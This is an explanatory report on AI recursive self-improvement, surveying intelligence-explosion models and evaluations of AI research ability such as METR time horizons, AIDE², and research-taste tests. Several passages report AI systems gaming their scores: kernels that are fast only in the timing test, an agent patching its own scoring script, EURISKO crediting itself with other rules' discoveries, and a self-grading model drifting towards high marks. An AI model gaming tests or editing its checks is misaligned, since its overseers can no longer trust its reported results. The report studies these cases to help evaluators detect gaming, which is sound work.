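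The largest omission is computing power for experiments and training, since X covers only the computers that run the AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily research labour and computing power can replace each other. With all research computing included, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, so extra labour could largely replace computers. The estimate fell to about zero when they considered experiments at the scale of the leading models, which means extra labour could do almost nothing to make up for a shortage of computing power.

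These results differ so much because nobody knows how much small experiments reveal about large models. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. If researchers can extrapolate from small models, as they sometimes already do, a shortage of computing power may not prevent one.

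AI researchers might also get in each other's way. Under Tadepalli's λ, each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this kind of extrapolation implausible and argues that technology must also improve our ability to use so much research effort at once.

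### If AI does all the research

In Tadepalli's model, the share of research that AI can do approaches 100% but never reaches it. An intelligence explosion is still possible, because the limit on research speed can rise fast enough as people's share of the work shrinks. But the model can't describe a laboratory with no human researchers.

Eth and Davidson start from that laboratory, where every task is automated and no human task holds back the rest. They express the balance between feedback and diminishing returns with a parameter, r, the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. Each doubling of software also doubles the AI workforce's output, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next two go as follows.

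| r | Second doubling (months) | Third doubling (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| 1.0 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 10.7 | 9.5 |
| 1.9 | 8.6 | 6.2 |

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

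Tadepalli's efficiency returns are the same quantity as r, applied to the cost of running AI, so both models have the same requirement for efficiency. They differ in how a weak task affects progress. In Eth and Davidson's model, it delays full automation, which is where their analysis begins. In Tadepalli's model, it slows research along the way, but an explosion can begin while people are still doing part of the work.

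Both models assume that better AI speeds up research immediately, but training, testing and installing a new AI system takes months. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that, with this delay, capability can't approach infinity at a finite date, as it does in the most explosive models, unless the time each cycle of improvement takes shrinks towards zero.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a related limit using a reproduction number like the one for epidemics. The number compares the further research gains that an improvement brings with the rate at which research gets harder, counting only gains that survive testing and make it into the next model. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes three months, an extra gain can't grow by more than about half every three months, however fast the agents work. Extra AI labour therefore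 can't make up for a slow evaluation step.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats the loop as a chain of effects and multiplies their strengths together, so one weak link can cancel several strong ones. By the paper's rough calculation, the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though they seem to be strengthening. In a research note on the paper, METR (2026) says the most uncertain link is the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress.

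### From eight times the code to faster research

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company cautions that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what the figure would imply for research. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helps with nothing else, and that a line of code is worth as much as before. In the simplest case, σ = 1, research output is multiplied by the code multiple raised to the power of coding's share of time before AI, which gives 8^0.5, or a 2.83-fold speed-up.

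The answer hardly changes with other values of σ, which here describes substitution between coding and everything else a researcher does.

| σ | Speed-up in coding needed to explain eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2.0 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers spend less time on coding as it gets faster. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time on coding as it gets faster, so a much smaller speed-up explains the same output. These effects nearly cancel, so the estimated speed-up of research as a whole is similar in both cases.

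The eightfold rise is impossible at σ = 0. Even with instant coding, researchers could at most double their other work, so they could use only twice as much code. Kwa concludes that σ is probably at least 0.5, which would mean Amdahl's law underestimates the speedup in this part of research.

But that conclusion assumes that researchers write code only when it is the best use of their time. A sceptic can instead argue that if research needs its inputs in fixed proportions, three quarters of the code engineers now merge adds nothing.

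Kwa takes this worry seriously, because AI often uses more lines for the same job and people now build tools they would never have bothered to write by hand. They may also code more because it has become fun. If the new code is one and a half times as wordy, and half of what remains is nearly useless, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 2.7-fold and the speed-up falls to 1.6. The result depends just as much on the assumption that coding took half of researchers' time. The original formula gives a speed-up of 1.9 if coding took 30% of their time and 4.3 if it took 70%.

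Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up routine code more than important code, and got a speed-up of 2.3 to 2.7 times. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree. The speed-up for the whole laboratory would be smaller, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb by which researchers who work 2.83 times as fast speed up research and development only 1.77 times. So even if the eightfold figure is correct, AI development would speed up by much less than eightfold.

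### When the easy ideas run out

Tadepalli's model assumes that a task AI can do today will be just as useful tomorrow. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, drop that assumption. They compare research to an orchard where a robot picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches, while people pick slowly and can reach everything. If a share λ of the apples hangs within the robot's reach (this λ has nothing to do with Tadepalli's), the share left on the tree is

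λ · e^(−h−a) + (1 − λ) · e^(−h)

where h and a are the human and robot effort so far, each scaled by how quickly it finds apples. Say 60% of the apples are within reach. Three units of robot effort leave 43% on the tree, and doubling the effort only brings that down to 40%. Three units of human effort leave 5%. One AI agent may therefore match one person for a week, but two agents don't match two people, because both go after the same apples.

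Each new model then gives research one burst of improvements. When its agents can find no more, progress returns to the human pace until a model arrives that can. Cunningham and Shetty estimate the size of this burst on a well-studied optimisation problem from a very loose reading of the evidence in March 2026. They put it at a week of skilled human work in one passage and about a month in another.

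Their evidence comes mostly from small training projects. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on code that trains a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the training time by around 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements, but most were adjustments to existing settings. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, a new training algorithm that people devised cut the time by 21%, while two contributions from AI systems saved about 1% each. These results are from early 2026 or before, and stronger models should find improvements that are harder to reach.

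In Tadepalli's model, a laboratory with 90% coverage and ten times as much AI labour as staff has eleven times its old research capacity for as long as it keeps its computers running. In the orchard model, the same laboratory gets a burst of progress and then slows down. An evaluator can distinguish the two forecasts by leaving one AI system to work on a problem for much longer, without human help, and checking whether it keeps making improvements.

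The orchard model can also produce an explosion, because AI that improves AI research extends its own reach. An explosion requires each doubling of the agents' reach to yield enough improvements to more than double the reach of the next generation. Whether it does depends on how many undiscovered ideas lie just above the present reach, which probably varies across AI research. Cunningham and Shetty expect plenty of easy gains in prompts and in the software around a model, where tests are cheap and quick. They expect far fewer in pretraining, where testing whether a change works at full scale is expensive. An AI system doing research could use up the easy gains around the model and still need people for the next advance in pretraining.

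## Test the system on research tasks with a clear score

AI systems make research gains most easily on tasks where they can test ideas quickly and with few resources, and these tasks are also the easiest to use for evaluating the systems. The evaluator sets a fixed goal, such as making a program faster without changing its output, and writes a second program that scores each attempt. The system can then try hundreds of ideas without waiting for a person. Skilled people also attempt the task, so that the evaluator can compare the system's score with a good researcher's.

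A good enough system eventually passes nearly every task on a pass-or-fail test. According to Anthropic, models took two years to go from low single digits to almost 100% on SWE-bench, where they have to fix real bugs in public software. On CORE-Bench, models have to rerun the code and data behind a published paper and confirm the results. Their scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. Neither test can now separate a good system from a better one. A score such as speed has no fixed maximum, so it stays useful for longer.

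### Speeding up training code

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much Claude can speed up code that trains a small AI model. The faster code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

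If the original code took an hour, the researcher's version would take 15 minutes, Opus 4's would take 20 minutes, and Mythos Preview's would take just over one minute. Mythos Preview's result is superhuman compared with a working day of human effort, but this doesn't show what a specialist could do in a month. The speedup also depends on how slow the original code was. Specialists have presumably worked for years on the code that trains a company's main model, so a 52-fold speedup on a small test program doesn't mean the next main model will cost a fifty-second as much to train.

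The test covers coding and a quick, small-scale version of forming and testing hypotheses. Claude doesn't have to decide whether speed is worth pursuing, and the correctness checks determine whether a change has broken anything.

### A research question with a floor and a ceiling

In April 2026 Anthropic published a test much closer to a real research project. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, which concerns whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Safety researchers care about this because people may have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Several Claude agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings and tried again.

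The floor of the score is how well the weak supervisor does by itself. The ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. The share of the gap that a method recovers is

(result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

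Two people working ordinary hours put in about 80 hours in a week, so the agents had around ten times as long. But the agents' time cost only about $22.50 an hour, and a laboratory choosing between people and agents for the next such problem would care more about cost than hours. The agents designed every experiment themselves, which the training-code test doesn't require, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

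The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The score did not reward methods for working on other models, so the 97% measures how well the agents searched within one experimental set-up. A company that wants RSI needs improvements that still work in its next main model. It could learn more from the same project by holding out a larger model that the agents never work on, and counting only the gains that also appear in that model.

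### One agent rewrites another

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe AIDE², a system in which an outer AI agent tries to improve an inner research agent by rewriting it. Their company, Weco AI, makes research agents, which use a language model to improve code, as measured by a score. In AIDE², the language models stay fixed, and only the inner agent's scaffolding can change, including how it picks which attempt to build on and what goes into each prompt.

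Each round works as follows:

1. The outer agent reads the earlier versions of the inner agent, with their grades, and proposes a rewrite.
2. The rewritten agent works on a set of tasks in machine-learning engineering, contest-style programming and the design of scaffolding. It has a fixed budget in dollars for each task.
3. It sees a public score while it works. At the end it submits one solution, which the system scores on private data.
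4. If its average private score beats the best so far, the next round starts from this version.

Because the budget is fixed, a better grade has to come from spending the money better. The private data make it harder for the inner agent to tune its solutions to the score that decides which version is kept.

In eight days without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. Seven of them set a new best grade, which rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two repeat runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

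The changes were the kind a good engineer might make. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring attempt, so nearly everything it tried descended from one early draft. The final version chooses among five strategies, ranging from conservative edits to aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on its best solution. Its prompts contain a short summary instead of the full history, which makes them between 7 and about 50 times shorter and leaves more of the budget for new attempts. When at least 15% of attempts fail, it adds the most common error messages to the prompt. It also has a rule for discounting lucky scores, but the rule never changed which solution the agent submitted.

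#### Did the gains hold on unseen tasks?

Picking the best of a hundred noisy grades favours lucky versions, so the researchers tested the agents on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. They compared the original agent, the version from step 47, the final version from step 85 and the production agent.

| Benchmark | Work | Tasks | Runs per task | Better of the two improved versions |
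|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Optimisation problems from programming contests | 10 | 10 | Step 85 |
| MLE-Bench | Machine-learning competitions | 22 | 3 | Step 47 |
| FML-Bench | Problems in realistic research code | 18 | 3 | Step 85 |
| WeatherBench 2 | Improving a physics-based weather model | 1 | 3 | Step 47 |

The final version matched or beat the production agent on all four benchmarks. The weather result is the most striking because no selection task resembled weather forecasting. Both improved versions found nearly the same solution in every run, while the original agent and the production agent each came close to it in at most one run. But this is a single task. The step-47 version also beat the final one on two of the four benchmarks, so the later rewrites did not help everywhere.

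#### Was the improved agent a better improver?

The production agent did all the rewriting in this run. The inner agent got better at research tasks, but it never used its new skill to improve an agent, so the run was not recursive in the strict sense.

Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately in what they call an ignition test. They had the step-47 version do the rewriting and compared it with the production agent. Each did three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same inner agent. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the step-47 version and 0.782 for the production agent. The step-47 version got close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the production agent. With three runs each, the researchers could not rule out chance, and they call the result inconclusive.

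Both averages are also close to the 0.778 that the original run reached. Five of that run's seven successful rewrites came in its first half. So progress on these tasks seems to flatten at about the same level whichever agent does the rewriting. One explanation is that better scaffolding can raise a fixed model's score only up to a limit. If so, a loop that also retrained the model might score higher.

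#### How often did it cheat?

Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. To look for it, the researchers had each agent speed up kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on a graphics chip, as measured by an isolated timing test. They then put the kernels into real training programs and checked how much of the speedup remained.

By this measure, the original agent cheated in 55% of 38 cases, the step-47 version in 39%, and the final version in 32%. The production agent cheated in 39%. Cheating fell substantially between the original agent and the final version, from about 21 cases to 12. The final version cheated in only about three fewer cases than the production agent, too few to mean much.

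The loop never scored the agents on cheating, but its design probably discouraged it. Tricks that raise only the public score don't help on private data, and one rewrite added to every coding prompt a reminder that a hidden test would decide the score.

The final agent also includes a more worrying rewrite, a patch that stops one task's private scoring script from crashing on all its test cases whenever a single case fails. The repair was legitimate, but an agent that can fix its own scoring script might also be able to make the scoring easier. Some of the rise in the grade may also have come from the repaired script, so the four outside benchmarks are better evidence of progress than the grade.

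### The length of task a system can finish

A 52-fold speed-up and a 97% recovery are on different scales, so nobody can combine them into one trend. METR uses human working time as a common unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do software, machine-learning and security tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt each task six times. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. In simplified form,

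P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and b is 1, the model has a 50% chance on a 40-hour task and an 80% chance on a 10-hour one.

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long the system works, and a system can still fail at tasks shorter than its horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it had about a 50% success rate on tasks of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% success rate came largely from being good at some tasks and bad at others of similar length.

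The table lists METR's estimates for successive models, as reported by Anthropic, by Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

| Model | Approximate date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | March 2025 | 1.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5 hours |
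| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The last estimate comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal, the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

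#### Why the horizon is getting hard to measure

The full title of METR's update adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that the tests have too few difficult tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When a model passes nearly every task, METR has to extrapolate to find the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%, and a few results on the longest tasks can change the estimate a lot. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

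*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's update added much longer tasks. But the human completion times for those tasks are estimates. Three successful human attempts at a month-long task would take three months of skilled work and give METR a single point on its chart.

Even measured human times are uncertain, because people work at different speeds and some fail the task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The analysis could not test whether METR's stronger professionals had taken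 the harder tasks, which would also affect the doubling time.

Multiplying the length of a task by a given factor doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, that tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. So some of the early growth in time horizons was easier than it looked, but this doesn't explain away the growth from hours to days.

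#### Horizons on real work

A time horizon of a working week on METR's tasks corresponds to a much shorter one at an actual company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 about its own research. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, which suggests a 50% horizon of only a few hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models, so the type of task seems to matter at least as much as its length.

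Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmarks are badly misleading. At 80% reliability, Naam finds that horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as those on real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. The exact multiples are weak evidence, because Naam estimates the benchmark horizons indirectly from a general index of AI capability. Real workloads may also include requests that nobody could fulfil, which would lower any system's 80% horizon.

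But we should expect a large gap, given how METR builds its tests. The tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and for the human times METR timed people who were new to the project. An employee who already knows the code would often be faster. METR also found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program checks the result.

Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general capability, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. Time horizons are thus better for comparing models than for estimating how much of a research job a model could take over.

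### OpenAI's self-improvement index

In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and published its score on an internal "RSI index". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI based the index on its own research, and the tasks include debugging research systems, making kernels and training recipes more efficient, running machine-learning experiments and improving another model. Huxiu, a Chinese technology site, reports in *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version, scored 57.9%, against 41.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had not published the full tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them, so the 57.9% is not a pass rate and doesn't mean that the model is 57.9% of the way to RSI.

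The missing weights matter because an average can hide a severe weakness. If the index gave equal weight to four kinds of task, a model that scored 57.9 on each would get 57.9 overall, but so would one that scored 95, 80, 45 and 11.6. If the scores are treated as amounts of useful work, and research needs all four kinds with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the appropriate average is the harmonic mean, which is still 57.9 for the even model but only about 30 for the uneven one. The gain over GPT-5.5 is just as ambiguous, because with equal weights a rise of 65 points on one kind of task would account for all of it.

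Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index*, last updated in October 2026, scores models' independent research against published results, human results and leading models' results. An evaluator still needs the scores for each kind of task.

OpenAI also announced that Sol had post-trained Luna, a smaller model, from a short prompt. Post-training is the stage after pretraining, when developers give a model specific skills and behaviour. Sol had to find suitable settings, choose the chips, start the run and check that it worked. An OpenAI researcher said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this. A colleague, Jason Liu, later said that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own post-training, and that Sol had adapted them for Luna. Liu estimated that this would otherwise have taken two researchers perhaps two extra weeks, The Decoder reports. This was valuable engineering, but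 Sol was adapting a method that others had already worked out.

### How to read a high score

A high score is evidence about the steps of research that the test includes, and people often supply the rest.

| Test | Research work it covers | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training-code test | Coding and very short experiments | The goal, the starting code and the correctness checks |
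| Weak-to-strong supervision | Hypotheses, experimental design, coding and interpretation | The problem and the scoring rubric |
| AIDE² | Proposing and coding changes to scaffolding | The tasks, the budgets and the rule for accepting changes |
| METR's time horizon | Well-specified software, machine-learning and security tasks | The tasks and the criteria for success |
| OpenAI's RSI index | Debugging, efficiency work, experiments and improving another model | The tasks, the weights and the formula |

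In the first four tests, the system never decides which problem a laboratory should use its computers for, and METR's newer tests of judgement produced weaker results. The tests also provide little evidence about changes to a model's core learning algorithm. According to Huxiu, most agents still did not change that algorithm on AI4AI-Bench, which tests AI systems' ability to improve AI.

A system can also get a high score by gaming the test. In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that wrote and revised its own rules of thumb. According to Huxiu, one of these rules earned a usefulness score near the maximum without discovering anything, by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a discovery. Something similar happened in Meta-Rewarding, a recent method in which a model grades answers and also grades its own grading. The grader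 gradually shifted towards giving high marks.

The most reliable sign of gaming is a gain that disappears when the conditions change, as with the kernels that were fast only in the timing test. An evaluator should also check what the system edited, because any change to the scoring program, its inputs or the clock needs an explanation, even if it looks like a repair. Impossibly good results are another sign. For example, a program that finishes before the chip could have done the arithmetic must have skipped some of the work. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several people review those runs before it finalizes the scores.

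Hidden tests also become less reliable with repeated use. AIDE² kept whichever version scored best on private data, so after 99 proposals the winner could have been lucky or overfitted to that data. Evaluators of such a loop need a fresh set of tasks for the final check, and they can use it only a few times before it has the same problem.

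## Test its judgement on research without a clear score

In a scored test, people have already decided what counts as success, but a research director has to decide that herself. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into three abilities: picking interesting problems, designing experiments, and interpreting results. All three are hard to test because an evaluator rarely has a right answer to compare with the response.

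A choice of problem can take months to pay off. An evaluator can ask experts instead of waiting, but experts disagree. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have turned down about half of the accepted papers, according to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

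Experts agree even less about research that nobody has done yet. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers scored research proposals, and when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a colleague agreed only 53% of the time. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently spots it with probability p. Two researchers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 53% when p is about 62%. A perfect judge would therefore match a given researcher's verdicts only about 62% of the time, and an evaluator who used those verdicts as the answer key would mark the judge wrong about 38% of the time.

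### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues wanted graders who knew the question better than a conference reviewer does. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an AI agent the main question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to grade what the agent wrote. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal numbers. The other was about how to raise an alarm when a model that works on tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, money for graphics chips and full web access.

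The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personality paper got 2 and the alarm paper got 1. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, wrote that its experiments and methods were "bizarre, and hard to understand".

Much of the work had gone well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faults on their rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

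The agents went wrong when they started testing those hypotheses. They tried them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them after poor first results. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The alarm agent discarded six approaches within fourteen hours and tried no others, although it had 110 hours left. It wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called it "a huge leap" to conclude this from a few failed signals.

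The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. In about fifteen rounds, that copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They left more than half of their running budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the page limit in their instructions.

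This could mean that models judge research better than they conduct it, in which case developers could train them on the reviewers' verdicts. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as perceptive, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. A fair test would include some good papers.

The collaborators also disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or got locked into an early conclusion. The answer affects how hard the problem is to fix. If the agents only got locked in, a simple program could restart them from scratch every day with a note of what had failed. The agents could already start fresh copies of themselves for this purpose but rarely did. Kirgis and colleagues also asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to repair the scaffold after their pilot runs. It made sweeping changes based on a single example and didn't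 fix the main problems.

#### How much can two papers show?

Two rejections are too few to show how often agents fail. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row in a quarter of such studies. The logs are better evidence because they show the same mistakes in run after run. The five runs were two pilots without extended reasoning, the two main runs, and a repeat of the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. In the repeat, the agent found and used real-world data, which was an improvement, but its experiments were also too small and its paper contributed nothing new. It spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused.

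The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to submit a paper whatever happened, which may have pushed them towards a negative result when they ran out of ideas. A software fault also reset the alarm agent's session 14 times and the personality agent's five times, and each time the agent lost some of its context. The two papers were about equally bad despite this difference, so the resets probably weren't the main cause.

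Nobody asked a human researcher to answer the same questions in six days. The original authors took far longer and used much more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left much of their budget unspent and that the graders criticised the choice of experiments, not the number. This is a good answer to the claim that the agents needed more resources, but it doesn't show how well a competent researcher new to the topic would have done in the same time.

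The core team also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They recruited collaborators with other views and released the reviews and many of the logs. Both models now have stronger successors, so the study is mainly evidence about agents from mid-2026. An evaluator at an AI company could easily repeat it, since the company always has unpublished projects and staff who know what happened in them.

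### The next step in a research session

Anthropic tested a much smaller judgement, the choice of what to do next. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of them, it found a moment where the researcher's next step took the session off course for a while. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed their own next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then decided whether the model's or the researcher's step was better.

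Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic calls this an early signal that models are getting better at the judgements AI research depends on.

The 64% comes only from moments when the researchers chose badly, so it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a fifth of a researcher's decisions were bad and the rest were strong, the model would do better on 0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20%, or about 29% of them. The real share of bad decisions is unknown, and many decisions are neither bad nor strong.

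A Claude model that judges other Claude models may also favour ideas that resemble its own. The 20% result shows that it doesn't always do so, but doesn't rule out a smaller bias. Hindsight is a bigger problem, because the judge has the outcome of the researcher's step, whereas nobody tried the model's step. Almost any alternative looks attractive when the researcher's step turned out badly, and alternatives look worse when it turned out well, so hindsight probably exaggerates the difference between 64% and 20%.

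The rise from 51% to 64%, about 17 more wins out of 129, is more informative than either figure because both models faced the same moments. An evaluator could compare the model with people directly by picking moments at random, before anyone knows how they turn out, and carrying out both the model's next step and the person's. That would take much more computing than asking a judge.

### Which of two proposals is better

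*TASTE* tests an earlier decision, whether a proposed project is worth doing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, in answer to questions taken mostly from human researchers' proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

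Baig and colleagues recorded these discussions and classified the disagreements. In 17% of cases, someone had misread the proposal. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. More careful reading fixes the misunderstandings, and experiments might eventually settle the factual disputes, but they can't determine how much weight novelty should get.

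Agreement rose from 53% to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only judgements made after discussion and with strong confidence. They then kept only pairs of proposals that the confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. To estimate how well people would do on these pairs, they compared the proposals using a score for each from a researcher who hadn't discussed it with the confident researcher. The proposal the confident researcher preferred scored higher 77% of the time.

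The best model, Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. The worst matched them on 41%, and guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting.

Part of the shortfall comes from pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. The models tended to prefer the proposal that answered it more closely, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 points. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 scored 69%, which is much closer to the researchers' score. Swapping the order of the proposals could also change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

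Being good at other work doesn't seem to give a model this kind of judgement. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on *TASTE*, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra may be similar, though this is only a commentator's impression. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as highly intelligent but very low in wisdom, and as good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly.

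A low score on *TASTE* doesn't prove that a model has bad taste, because the answer key records which proposals researchers prefer, not which projects succeed. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. Both sets of judgements may therefore have been hasty. *TASTE* also excludes contested pairs. A research director's hardest choices are often between two proposals that good colleagues disagree about, and *TASTE* can't be used to determine who is right about those.

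### Choosing experiments towards a fixed target

AI systems do far better when the goal is fixed and they only have to choose how to reach it. Jaffe and Sherburn built eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts, that separate choosing experiments from coding them. The system under test describes an experiment in words, and a second AI agent, the same one for every system tested, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The system can then plan its next experiment, until it has used 40 hours on one graphics chip or five days have passed.

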